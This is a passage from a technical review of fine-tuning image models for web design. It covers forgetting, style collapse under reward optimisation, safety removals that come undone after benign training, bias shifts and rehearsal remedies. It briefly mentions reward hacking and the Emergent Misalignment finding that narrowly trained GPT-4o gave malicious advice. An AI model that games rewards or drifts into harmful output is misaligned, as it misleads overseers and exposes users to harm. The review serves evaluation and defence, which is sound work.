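Fine-tuning on a large dataset preserves a model's range only in the ways that the dataset itself varies. If nearly all the web pages in it have pale backgrounds and neat columns, adding more of them reinforces that style. Large-scale web training might therefore preserve the model's ability to draw most subjects but still change how its pictures look. None of these experiments tests that prediction.

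The learning rate may matter more than the size of the dataset. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that language models forgot catastrophically above a certain learning rate, but that suitable settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. The same was true of a model with 14 billion parameters, so model size alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Colasurdo and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate to a fifth reduced the damage from their training sequence to a seventh.

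Most of the losses in *Tune for Retention* appeared in tests where the model had to write an answer. If image models behave similarly, Laria's results could understate the loss, because they measure how well a model recognises things rather than how well it draws them.

How much a model forgets also depends on the new data and the optimizer. In the *Sharpness-aware* experiments, language models generally forgot most after training on code or mathematics and least after training on music. At the same loss on the new data, Muon-based optimizers caused 1.6 to 2.1 times as much forgetting as the more common AdamW.

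So many factors affect the loss that a web-design team can't estimate its own by scaling up Laria's figures. It would learn more from a small trial. The team could train copies of one model on 5, 500 and 50,000 web pages, with the same learning rate and number of steps, to see whether a more varied dataset reduces the damage. It could then train the 50,000-page copy for longer to see how much damage the extra steps do.

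## How do style and variety shift?

A fine-tuned model can pass every test of what it can draw and still draw everything in the same style. A prompt such as "an old fisherman mending a net" specifies the subject but not the light, colours or framing. Fine-tuning can change how the model fills in those details without harming its ability to draw a fisherman. Prompts for a fisherman, a lighthouse and a medieval map might then all produce recognisable pictures with soft light, pale colours and an empty margin on the left. An object detector would miss this change because the subjects are still recognisable.

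Fine-tuning can shift the average look of a model's images or reduce their variety. Suppose a team generates many portraits of the fisherman and records the brightness of each background, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The starting model's portraits average 40, with a standard deviation of 20. One fine-tuned model averages 60 with the same standard deviation, so its backgrounds are lighter overall but still range from dim to bright. A second fine-tuned model also averages 40, but its standard deviation is only 5, so nearly all its backgrounds have a similar brightness.

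Comparing averages would detect only the first change, and a diversity score based on pairs of pictures would detect only the second. FID responds to both but doesn't separate them. When each picture is described by a single number, FID is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations, which gives 400 for the first model and 225 for the second. The colour drift that Laria and colleagues measured could also include both kinds of change.

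It also matters whether the model can still draw other styles on request, such as a grainy night scene. Users can get around a strong default look with a few extra words, but only if the model follows them. OneIG-Bench measures variety among pictures generated from the same prompt. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivGenBench, which tests explicit requests instead. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 each for people's identity, artistic style, layout, and light and colour.

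### Fine-tuning on a few attractive pictures

Surprisingly few pictures can change a model's look. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained a model on 1.1 billion captioned images and then fine-tuned it on 2,000. Automatic filters had cut a pool of billions to 200,000, general annotators cut that to 20,000, and annotators who knew the principles of photography picked the final set. They were instructed to favour vibrant colours, strong contrast, light from an angle and uncluttered backgrounds, and to avoid monochrome images.

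Dai and colleagues suspected that the model could already make beautiful pictures and only needed steering towards them. The effect of very small datasets supports this. Before fine-tuning, annotators preferred the model's pictures to those of SDXL, a rival model, in 24.8 percent of comparisons. Fine-tuning on just 100 pictures, too few to teach the model much about new subjects, raised that to 60.3 percent, and using all 2,000 raised it to 67.0 percent.

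Dai and colleagues warned that training too long on a small dataset causes overfitting and narrows the range of things the model can draw. They stopped after at most 15,000 steps, although the loss was still falling. At 64 pictures per step, they used each picture at most about 480 times. They found the stopping point by trial, so a team with different data would have to find its own.

With this limit, Dai and colleagues saw no loss of general ability. Annotators found the fine-tuned model's pictures more attractive than the original's in 82.9 percent of comparisons on one set of prompts and 91.2 percent on another. They judged the fine-tuned model's pictures more faithful to the prompt in 36.7 percent of comparisons and less faithful in 21.0 percent on one set, and 47.9 and 18.5 percent on the other. The rest were ties. The researchers credit the hand-written captions for the improvement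 in faithfulness. Sketches and cartoons also became more attractive.

Like arena votes, these comparisons use single pictures, so they provide little evidence about variety. Annotators also judged attractiveness without seeing the prompt, so the fine-tuned model could win with a vivid street even if the prompt asked for a bleak, colourless one.

### Krea and the "AI look"

By 2025, Krea was arguing that image models had become too alike. That summer it released FLUX.1 Krea [dev] with Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX models, to get away from the "AI look" of waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and shiny, bright surfaces. In an explanation quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea partly blames aesthetic scorers, models that rate how attractive a picture is. Krea found that LAION Aesthetics, which developers often use to choose training images, strongly favours women,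 blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. It considers such scorers useful for removing bad images, but says that relying on them to find good ones passes their biases on to the model.

Developers still rely on aesthetic scores. To build *Fine-T2I*, a public fine-tuning dataset, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated one to three candidate pictures per prompt, kept the one with the highest aesthetic score and discarded any that scored 5.5 or less. The dataset has about 6 million generated pictures. For its 168,000 real photographs, the team started from photographers' sharing sites, because a single score can miss subtle choices of composition and lighting.

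Krea's other explanation is that developers average people's tastes. Suppose one user rates a fashion photograph 10 and a minimalist drawing 2, another rates them the other way round, and both give a soft, tidy picture 7. The photograph and the drawing each average 6, so a model trained to please the average user learns to make the soft, tidy picture, even though it is neither user's favourite. Krea sees no such problem with text rendering or anatomy, where there is a right answer and more varied data helps.

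Krea therefore chose its data to fit a definite artistic direction. *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details* summarises the process. Krea started from a model that Black Forest Labs had not yet polished, because most open-weights models already had too fixed a look. It fine-tuned that model on hand-picked images and some generated by its earlier model, Krea 1, and then applied preference tuning. Fewer than a million examples were enough, and overfitting to certain styles often worked better than aiming for general appeal. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model*, another summary, describes pretraining as the stage that covers as many styles and subjects as possible, and post-training as a deliberate collapse towards a chosen look.

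Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* also uses the word "opinionated", but explains it as offering "pleasant surprises in the form of diverse, visually interesting images". Being diverse is different from being distinctive, because a model's images can look unlike those of all its rivals and still look like one another. FLUX.1 Krea's human preference scores are on a par with those of an earlier commercial FLUX model, but they don't show whether its images are distinctive, diverse or both.

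The informal test in *the rise of opinionated models* doesn't either. It used a language model to describe three photographs, then gave the descriptions to FLUX.1 Krea and OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI's pictures were shinier, and in one case followed the description more closely. Detailed prompts worked better than vague ones such as "a beautiful person", because vague prompts mainly revealed differences in content. This test, too, compared only one picture per model for each prompt.

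Krea's stated aim changed with Krea 2, announced in May 2026. The company now says it wants AI to be an "unopinionated" medium, and it offers a control for how much the pictures in a batch should differ. When preparing the training data, Lee and colleagues used quality scores to drop extremely poor images but not to favour high-scoring ones, because a scorer may penalise motion blur that a photographer intended. They also kept AI-generated images out of pretraining because they found that even a small share skewed the model's output.

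The later stages still push Krea 2 towards a particular aesthetic. Lee and colleagues chose the fine-tuning images for their looks, and a model of general aesthetic preference has the most influence on reinforcement learning. According to Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* page, Large had "softer post-training" than Medium and produces rawer, more flexible results. This fits the idea that lighter post-training preserves variety, but Large is also more than twice the size of Medium, which could explain some of the difference.

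### The case for a house style

Many users write short prompts and want a good picture the first time. *The rise of opinionated models* argues that only a small group of enthusiasts and professionals will work to steer a model away from its default look. It expects animation studios to train opinionated models for their own use. A company might do the same if its website needs many illustrations in a consistent style.

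The argument is weaker for a model with many different customers, since an undertaker and a toy shop shouldn't get the same pastel palette. Lee and colleagues object that when image models converge on a few polished defaults, they become less useful for exploring styles and moods.

Much of this disagreement disappears if the model still responds to requests for other styles. The undertaker can then get around a pastel default by adding a few words to the prompt. But if fine-tuning has weakened the model's response to "sombre" or "black and white", those words no longer help, and the undertaker needs another model. A team that wants a house style can check for this by prompting the starting and fine-tuned models for the same subject in twenty named styles. The most important styles to include are those the team's data excluded, such as monochrome in Emu's case.

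### How maximising a reward reduces variety

The usual objective in reinforcement learning is the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. According to *Flow-DPPO* (2026), the penalty discourages both forgetting and reward hacking, in which the score rises without a real improvement. For one prompt, let p₀(x) be the starting model's probability of making picture x, p(x) the tuned model's probability, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximise

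Σ p(x)·r(x) − b·Σ p(x)·log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from p₀, and b sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible p, shifting a little probability from one picture to another brings no gain, so r(x) − b·log[p(x)/p₀(x)] has the same value for every picture. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) ∝ p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/b)

Suppose the starting model makes 20 percent of its portraits as glossy photographs, 50 percent as grainy film photographs and 30 percent as ink drawings. The reward model gives glossy photographs a slightly higher score (1.0) than film photographs (0.8) or ink drawings (0.5). The table shows the result as the penalty weakens.

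| Penalty b | Glossy | Grainy film | Ink | Average reward | Chance that two portraits share a style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.75 | 38% |
| 1 | 25% | 52% | 23% | 0.78 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 50% | 11% | 0.84 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 25% | 0.7% | 0.95 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 4% | under 0.01% | 0.99 | 92% |

In this example, the average style shifts before variety drops sharply. At b = 0.3, the share of glossy portraits has nearly doubled and most of the ink drawings are gone, but two portraits are only slightly more likely to share a style. By b = 0.05, almost all the portraits are glossy. The average reward keeps rising as b falls, so a team that tracks only the reward sees steady improvement.

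Without any penalty, a model earns the most reward by producing only the highest-scoring style. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) derives the same result for reinforcement learning that scores each picture separately. Under this scoring, the twentieth glossy portrait earns as many points as the first, so repetition doesn't lower the model's reward.

The formula also implies that two styles with the same reward keep the same ratio between their shares, however weak the penalty is. A reward for correct spelling should therefore change the mix of styles less than a reward for beauty, though it could still favour plain backgrounds if the model spells more accurately on them. Real training stops short of the ideal solution and adds random variation, so the formula shows which way the shares will tend to move but not their exact values.

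Choosing training pictures with a scorer creates similar pressure without reinforcement learning. Suppose a team repeatedly samples three portraits from the starting model in the example and keeps the one with the highest reward. The selected set is 48.8 percent glossy, 48.5 percent grainy film and only 2.7 percent ink. The selection for *Fine-T2I* should be less drastic, because many of its prompts specify one of 11 styles, so an ink drawing is mostly compared with other ink drawings. The scorer still determines which pictures are kept within each style.

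### Experiments with Flow-GRPO and later methods

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted GRPO, the group-based method that SenseTime also used, to flow-matching models. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three separate tasks. With the KL penalty, its accuracy rose from 63 to 95 percent on GenEval and from 59 to 92 percent at writing given words on a sign, while four automatic measures of picture quality, on a separate set of varied prompts, did not fall.

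The third task was to score highly on PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures. When the team left out the penalty here too, picture quality held up but visual diversity collapsed. The quality measures could not have detected this loss of diversity because they score each picture separately. With a suitable penalty, training took longer but reached the same high reward while preserving quality. Liu and colleagues also found that using the penalty was not equivalent to stopping training earlier.

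Chen and colleagues object that Flow-GRPO's evaluation has no numerical measure of diversity, and that developers must find the right penalty by trial and error. They also argue that a penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't correct the direction. In the three-style example, raising b slows the move towards gloss, but the reward model still scores gloss highest.

In the team's own example, a prompt asked for minimalism, but the picture came out oily and over-rendered. HPS-v2.1, a widely used reward model, gave it a high score, while a human gave it a low one. When the team added "realistic" to the text that the reward model compared with a glossy picture, the score fell, closer to human judgement.

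Their method, D²-Align, automates this correction. HPS-v2.1 turns the prompt and the picture into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. D²-Align first freezes the image model and learns an adjustment to the prompt's numbers that raises the scores of the pictures the model already makes. It then freezes the adjustment and trains the image model on the corrected reward, which probably leaves the model less to gain from adding gloss. Chen and colleagues report greater diversity and higher human preference than with earlier methods, including Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which can combine several reward models. Those two needed more than 250 training steps to approach the score that D²-Align reached in fewer. Since the team designed DivGenBench alongside the method, an independent test would be stronger evidence.

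Krea instead added a reward for differences among pictures when training its prompt expander, so near-copies earn fewer points. The reward has to measure the right differences, though, because a model could otherwise score well by varying the background colour while drawing the same face.

Fine-tuning a model to maximise a reward can make its pictures less varied, or make their content unrecognisable. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls the first problem "diversity collapse" and the second "semantic collapse". It checks for diversity collapse with two measures of visual difference between pairs of pictures, and for semantic collapse with several preference models that also take the prompt as input. A team needs both checks, because a model can produce varied pictures that are meaningless or good pictures that are nearly identical.

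### Web pages that look alike

Designers have complained in 2026 that new websites are hard to tell apart. In *The web is losing its personality*, Shadeed asked Claude to design a page for an imaginary banking company in one attempt. The result had a small label above a large headline, two buttons and a row of three impressive numbers. Shadeed then changed the words and colours to make pages for a coffee roaster and a dry cleaner. When the pages are blurred, visitors can't tell which business is which.

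He lists other common signs of such pages, including headlines with a colour gradient, glowing blobs of colour and claims of "no fluff". He accepts that each can be a valid choice but objects to using them where they aren't needed. He thinks the pages look alike because a language model gives the most common answer to a problem, whereas a designer draws on personal experience.

This complaint is mainly about language models that write code, and Shadeed illustrates it without measuring it. He made the coffee and dry-cleaning versions himself, so they show that one layout can serve any business, but not that Claude would return the same layout for all three. Some of the sameness may come from shared templates and design fashions, which people follow too.

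Image models could develop the same problem in the ways described above. If most training pages have a centred headline over a gradient, fine-tuning makes that the default. If designers then slightly prefer such pages, or a reward model scores them slightly higher, preference tuning can turn a common layout into nearly the only one. SenseTime's trouble with unrequested dark backgrounds shows that a design model can pick up such a habit. But the accounts of Ming-Image-Design, SenseTime's infographic model and DesignDiffusion give no figures for how alike their pages look, so Shadeed's complaint may not apply to them.

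A team could turn Shadeed's blurring into a measurement. It would give the starting model and the design model the same expanded prompts, and have each generate twenty home pages for a bank, twenty for a coffee roaster and twenty for a dry cleaner. It would then blur the pages enough to hide the words and calculate the visual similarity between pages for different businesses. If similarity is much higher for the design model, fine-tuning has probably made its layouts more uniform. The team should then request specific alternatives, such as a page laid out like a newspaper or one without a headline, and count how often each model produces them. If the pages are turned into code, the team should repeat the comparison on the finished sites, because the language model that writes the code may bring back the familiar label, gradient and row of figures.

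## Can domain training weaken safety measures or change social bias?

Some developers and researchers train image models not to depict certain things, such as nudity, violence, a celebrity or a particular artist's style. They can also correct a biased default, so that the prompt "a CEO" produces women about as often as men. Both kinds of change are stored in the same weights that domain training later alters, so training on web pages could accidentally undo them.

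One removal method, ESD, trains the network to respond to an unwanted phrase as if there were no prompt. Another, UCE, directly calculates new values for the cross-attention weights. After either method, the network may still retain much of what it learned about the subject. If so, later training can bring the subject back.

Other safety measures are separate from the model. A filter can reject a prompt before it reaches the model or check the finished picture. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter replaces any picture it classifies as explicit with a black one. Domain training leaves such a filter unchanged but changes the pictures it has to classify.

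### Suppressed content that returns

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested two removal methods, ESD and SDD, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After removing nudity, they trained the model further on one of three collections of anime-style pictures. They had checked by hand that none of the pictures was explicit. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures with exposed body parts, averaged over prompts that asked for nudity and prompts that only hinted at it.

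| Removal method | Before anime training | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, full fine-tuning | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, adapters | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| SDD, full fine-tuning | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, adapters | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

The first row is a control with no removal. Anime training slightly lowered the rate of nudity there, so the increases in the other rows come from weakened protection, not from explicit content in the new pictures. The increase was largest with Danbooru, a collection the team chose because it lies near the boundary between safe and unsafe, but even pictures of Pokémon had an effect.

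Other suppressed content also returned. After full fine-tuning, a classifier marked 65 percent of pictures as inappropriate on average, up from 47 percent before fine-tuning but below the original model's 82 percent. Van Gogh's style, which the team had removed, also partly came back.

Kim and colleagues found that nudity returned early in training, before the model had picked up the anime style, so a short training run isn't necessarily safe. Larger training sets tended to produce more unsafe pictures as training went on. But when the team trained an adapter on a model that full fine-tuning had made safer, the share of unsafe pictures hardly changed, going from 9.2 to 8.9 percent.

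As a remedy, the team kept the safety change in its own adapter, trained the anime adapter without it, and then used both together. With ESD, nudity after anime training averaged 6.1 percent this way, compared with 17.1 percent when the safety adapter was active during training. This method works only if the safety change exists as a separate file.

The evidence on FLUX.1 [dev], a newer model, is weaker. When prompts mentioned an artist's signature, 3 percent of the model's pictures contained one before it was fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures and 25 percent did afterwards, although the Pokémon pictures had no signatures. Kim and colleagues presume that the developer had suppressed signatures, but the developer hasn't published what safety training the model received.

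### When a filter catches less

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* tested UCE, a different removal method. It used 50 prompts from a benchmark of unsafe requests, and people judged the resulting pictures. The further training used 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga Naruto. DoRA, in the last row, is a variant of LoRA.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blacked out by the filter |
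|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| After the safety edit | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edit, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edit, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edit, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

More unsafe pictures got past the filter after training with each of the three methods, but not necessarily because the edit had failed. The filter blacked out seven of the edited model's pictures before full fine-tuning and none after it. If all seven were unsafe, the model made nine unsafe pictures before full fine-tuning and eight after it. The model may therefore have been no less safe than before, while the filter caught fewer unsafe pictures, possibly because it recognises nudity less reliably in drawings than in photographs. With LoRA, the same total rose from nine to 15, which is better evidence that the edit weakened.

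FLUX.1 [schnell] showed a similar pattern, with 11 unsafe pictures at first, three after the edit and seven after further training. With only 50 prompts, a rise from three to seven could be due to chance.

### How general is the effect?

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, compared 11 removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained each protected model on ordinary photographs, on pictures with captions in other languages, or on artistic or medical images. Then they scored how well the protection held:

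robustness = 1 / (1 + exp(change in harmfulness))

A score of 0.5 means no change, and a lower score means that harmful output increased. Three of the 11 methods scored below 0.5 after artistic training, two after medical training, four after training on ordinary photographs, and six after training with non-English captions (averaged over Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi). A test with English captions may therefore not cover the case of a company that captions its web pages in Hindi.

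The loss of safety that Alam and colleagues measured seems milder than the general collapse they describe. They measure harmfulness in percent, so if they applied the formula as written, the lowest score after training on photographs (0.149) corresponds to a rise of only 1.7 percentage points. Their warning that other measures can miss the problem is more convincing, because image quality improved after training for all 11 methods, and prompt-following improved or stayed the same.

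In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found much larger changes with several of the same methods. They removed violence, hate, harassment and self-harm from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained it on other pictures. The share of unsafe pictures rose from 55 to 84 percent with ESD and from 32 to 88 percent with a method called EraseDiff. With UCE it rose only from 65 to 67 percent, but most of the pictures were already unsafe before this training, so a small rise may mean only that a method removed little.

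These experiments mostly used older Stable Diffusion models and removal methods from research papers. None used web pages, so it is unknown how much protection a 2026 model would lose in web-design training.

### Harmful pictures that nobody asked for

Most of these tests used prompts that invite unsafe pictures. An ordinary customer of a web-design product is more likely to ask for a website for a swimwear shop or a medical clinic, so it matters whether innocent prompts also produce suppressed content.

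Suriyakumar and colleagues saw something like this with harmless objects. They removed several objects, including cars, from a model and then trained it on pictures of other things. When they asked it for an aeroplane, which they had not removed, it sometimes drew a car. Four of the seven removal methods showed this fault in at least one test. They didn't report a similar test with violence or nudity.

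Narrow training can cause broader problems in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this effect consistently in only two of 12 open models. There appears to be no published test of whether narrow training on harmless pictures makes an image model produce harmful ones on unrelated prompts, and the language-model results don't establish whether it would.

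### Who the model draws by default

When a user prompts for "a lawyer" without further description, the model determines the person's age, skin colour and gender. Fine-tuning on pages scraped from company websites might make the people it generates more like those in stock photographs, but nobody seems to have measured this for a web-design model.

The closest before-and-after test is in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, which used UCE to balance the genders in six professions and then trained the model on Naruto pictures or, with DreamBooth, on individual objects and pets. The paper defines its score as the distance from an even split. That can't exceed 0.5, yet the scores go up to 0.98. They make more sense as the share of one gender, with 0.5 as an even split:

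| Average over six professions | Without the gender edit | With the gender edit |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| After full fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| After DoRA | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| After LoRA | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| After DreamBooth | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The paper concludes that every training method degraded the correction, but it counts a change in either direction as degradation. On average, most of the correction remained. Further training hardly changed the average balance in the unedited model.

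Scores for individual professions changed more. After full fine-tuning, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.70 for CEOs and from 0.52 to 0.72 for farmers. But the test used only 30 pictures per profession, so a share near one half has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. CLIP, which identified the genders, also makes mistakes. In *BiasIG* (2026), CLIP correctly identified sex in 87 percent of generated pictures, race in 71 percent and age group in 38 percent.

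Preference tuning shifts social bias in a clearer direction. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tuned a small model that draws only faces to score highly on PickScore. They compared 1,000 faces made from the same seeds before and after tuning. The faces became younger and more often female, and many that a classifier had labelled non-white were labelled white after tuning. When tuned with a different reward model, Stable Diffusion 1.5 also drew faces that an automatic measure rated as more attractive.

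The cause is probably the human choices behind the reward models. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of faces that were all presented as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. The tendency was weaker when people were asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference. A web-design team that collects votes on whole pages could run into the same problem if the pages contain faces. To avoid it, the team could ask about layout and legibility separately, or use the same photograph in both versions of a page.

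Comparisons of public models suggest that fine-tuning can increase or reduce bias. *INFELM* (2025) found that the original Stable Diffusion models tended to be less biased than versions of Realistic Vision, a fine-tuned model that generated people with a narrow range of skin tones and an uneven gender balance. But Openjourney v4, also fine-tuned, had the best skin-tone result of all the models tested, despite a relatively strong gender bias. In *TrueSkin* (2025), training SDXL on images with explicit skin-tone descriptions brought the skin tones it generated closer to those in the prompt.

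In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) use "bias" to mean more than social bias. They tested 103 models on prompts for everyday objects. A classifier failed to find the requested object in 8.3 percent of pictures from anime models, compared with 0.2 percent from general ones. These results don't show what kinds of people the models draw by default.

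### What to check before release

Model cards may say little about a model's safety or bias. The card for *Boogu-Image-0.1*, an open model from 2026, recommends the base version for fine-tuning and warns that outputs may be "inaccurate, biased, or otherwise inappropriate". It doesn't give rates for these problems or say which content, if any, the developers trained the model to avoid. It leaves content moderation and compliance checks to users. A team that fine-tunes such a model has to measure safety and bias itself.

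To test safety, the team can give both models an established set of unsafe prompts and ordinary design requests in sensitive areas, such as swimwear, health care and children's products. It should score the pictures both before and after the filter. Otherwise it can't distinguish a less safe model from a filter that catches less. The prompts should cover every language the product supports, and each prompt needs several seeds. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a model can pass with one fixed seed and still produce unsafe pictures with others. Even if 300 pictures contain nothing unsafe, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent.

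People should review some of the results because automatic safety judges make mistakes. When Alam and colleagues checked theirs against human reviewers, the judges missed 11 percent of unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe ones. With those error rates, a rise in unsafe pictures from 2 to 6 percent would be measured as a rise from about 12 to 15 percent.

To test for social bias, the team can request pages and separate portraits for a range of professions without describing the person, then compare the apparent age, skin colour and gender of the people shown. Reliably detecting a change from 50 to 60 percent takes nearly 400 pictures from each model. BiasIG's specially trained judge identified these characteristics correctly 98 percent of the time on average, so it is a better choice than CLIP, though its accuracy on small faces within web pages is untested. Some of the prompts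 should be as long as the product's real ones, because *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that bias grew as prompts became more complex. It also found that a model's built-in instructions can add to the bias, so the team should read what its prompt expander writes about people whom the user didn't describe.

The team should also prompt the model for specific people, such as an elderly woman with dark skin or a man with a plain face, because optimizing for a reward can override such a request. Mannering and colleagues showed this without changing a model's weights. They prompted PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise the score from a reward model. Average attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

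## Does rehearsing old material or imitating the old model prevent the loss?

Fine-tuning on web pages can make a model worse at portraits because the training loss measures only its performance on web pages. Several methods therefore also train the model to keep drawing general pictures well or to keep making the same predictions as the starting model.

In the model with two weights, training on the web page alone ended at (1, 2) and doubled the photo's output. Training on both the web page and the photo ended at (2, 1), the only weights that give the right output for both prompts.

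Rehearsal can reduce the drift on a prompt outside the training set without eliminating it. Suppose a third prompt, for a poster, counts as half a web page, so its numbers are (0.5, 1). The starting model gives it an output of 1. Training on the page alone raises that to 2.5, while training on both the page and the photo raises it to 2. Rehearsing the photo therefore cuts the poster's drift from 1.5 to 1.

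No team can rehearse every prompt, so it has to hope that the pictures it does rehearse also protect the prompts it leaves out. Lee and colleagues searched their captions for about five million subjects when they trained Krea 2. If a web-design team trains for 10,000 steps with 64 pictures per step, and half of those are general pictures, it rehearses 320,000 general pictures. That is about one for every 16 subjects, without counting styles or combinations of subjects.

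### Mixing in general pictures

The simplest form of rehearsal fills a share m of each batch with general pictures and their captions. On average, the loss becomes

L = (1 − m)·L(web pages) + m·L(general pictures)

Both parts use the ordinary training loss. Setting m = 0 gives plain domain training, and a larger m puts more weight on what the model could already do.

DreamBooth's safeguard, prior preservation, is a narrow version of the same idea. While the model learns one particular dog, it rehearses the starting model's pictures of ordinary dogs:

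L = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖² + λ·E‖ε′ − ε_θ(x′_t, c′)‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the noise added to a picture of the new dog, given the caption c. The second term, whose symbols have a prime, is the same error for a picture of an ordinary dog, and λ sets the weight of this rehearsal term.

Laria and colleagues varied the number of rehearsed pictures and found that the first 50 brought most of the improvement. With none, the fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion labelled 63.2 percent of the CIFAR10 photographs correctly, although results varied widely between copies. The figure rose to 76.1 percent with 50 pictures and 77.1 percent with 2,000 of the same kind, compared with 81.6 percent for the starting model. Colour drift fell from 0.87 with none to 0.64 with 50 and 0.51 with 2,000.

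Prior preservation in its original form suits web design badly, because the equivalent of "ordinary dogs" would be web pages drawn by the starting model, and the team wants to change how the model draws web pages. A design team needs rehearsal pictures from outside its domain, and Laria's test doesn't show how many would be enough.

### Storing compressed pictures

A team that trains a model first on web pages and later on posters could also rehearse its own earlier training pictures. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* stores such pictures as latents, together with their prompts. At each training step, the program draws stored latents at random and adds the loss on them to the loss on the current subject, with equal weight.

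A latent took 64 kilobytes and a picture about 3 megabytes, so 30 megabytes could hold 480 latents or 10 pictures. The table shows the results for the sequence of five subjects that began with a dog. Forgetting is the average fall in similarity to the training photographs, in percentage points. The diversity score is for pictures of the dog made after training on all five subjects.

| Method | Storage | Forgetting | Diversity |
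|---|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal | none | 16.2 | 1.13 |
| 10 pictures | 30 MB | 13.6 | 1.17 |
| 100 pictures | 300 MB | 7.3 | 1.34 |
| 480 latents | 30 MB | 4.8 | 1.66 |
| 4,800 latents | 300 MB | 2.2 | 1.80 |
| All subjects trained together | all data | 0.3 | 1.68 |

Rehearsal worked here, but the advantage of latents over pictures probably comes from having more of them. The compressor was frozen, so a stored picture and its latent give the denoising network much the same training signal. The figure of 3 megabytes per picture is for uncompressed files with 32 bits per value. An ordinary JPEG of 512 by 512 pixels often takes 100 kilobytes or less, which removes most of the saving. With only 8 to 15 photographs per subject, 480 latents could cover every earlier photograph several times with different prompts. A team with a million web pages can't rehearse its earlier material so thoroughly.

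The same experiments measured the price of remembering:

| Weight on rehearsal | Forgetting | Similarity, first subject (%) | Similarity, last subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 81.7 | 72.2 |

A weight of 0.9 protected the first subject best, but the model learned the last one less well.

One variant, which replayed the stored latents most similar to the current subject instead of random ones, forgot more than the model with no rehearsal (18.5 points against 16.2). The proposed explanation is that, while learning a cat, the model kept rehearsing the few dogs that looked most like cats and lost the rest. By the same reasoning, a web-design team shouldn't rehearse only pictures that resemble web pages, even though those may drift most.

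### Matching the starting model's predictions

Output matching changes what the network has to predict for the rehearsed pictures. In the version by Laria and colleagues, called drift correction, the target is the starting model's prediction instead of the true noise:

L = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖² + λ·E‖ε_old(x′_t, c′) − ε_θ(x′_t, c′)‖²

Here ε_old is the prediction of the starting model, whose weights stay frozen. In rectified-flow models, the velocity takes the place of the noise.

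Using the starting model's prediction as the target, instead of the actual noise, removes a source of drift. No network can work out the exact noise from a noisy picture, so even the starting model has some error on the rehearsed pictures when the noise is the target. Training can reduce that error by memorising the pictures, which changes the weights needlessly. With the starting model's prediction as the target, the error begins at zero and rises if the new model's predictions change.

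Drift correction gave much better results than prior preservation alone. The table compares the two on the earlier classification tests, showing the percentage labelled correctly and the largest fall for any class, in points. The drift-correction copies also used prior preservation, but leaving it out made little difference.

| Photographs | Starting model | DreamBooth | With drift correction | Worst class, DreamBooth | Worst class, drift correction |
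|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 81.60 | 75.92 | 80.98 | −32.4 | −14.0 |
| STL10 | 93.00 | 91.30 | 93.36 | −18.6 | −4.4 |
| Flowers | 50.00 | 46.61 | 49.29 | −64.0 | −42.0 |
| Pets | 86.87 | 82.61 | 86.64 | −36.4 | −17.1 |
| ObjectNet | 28.50 | 25.26 | 27.72 | −56.0 | −42.0 |
| Food | 71.09 | 65.48 | 69.07 | −56.0 | −44.0 |
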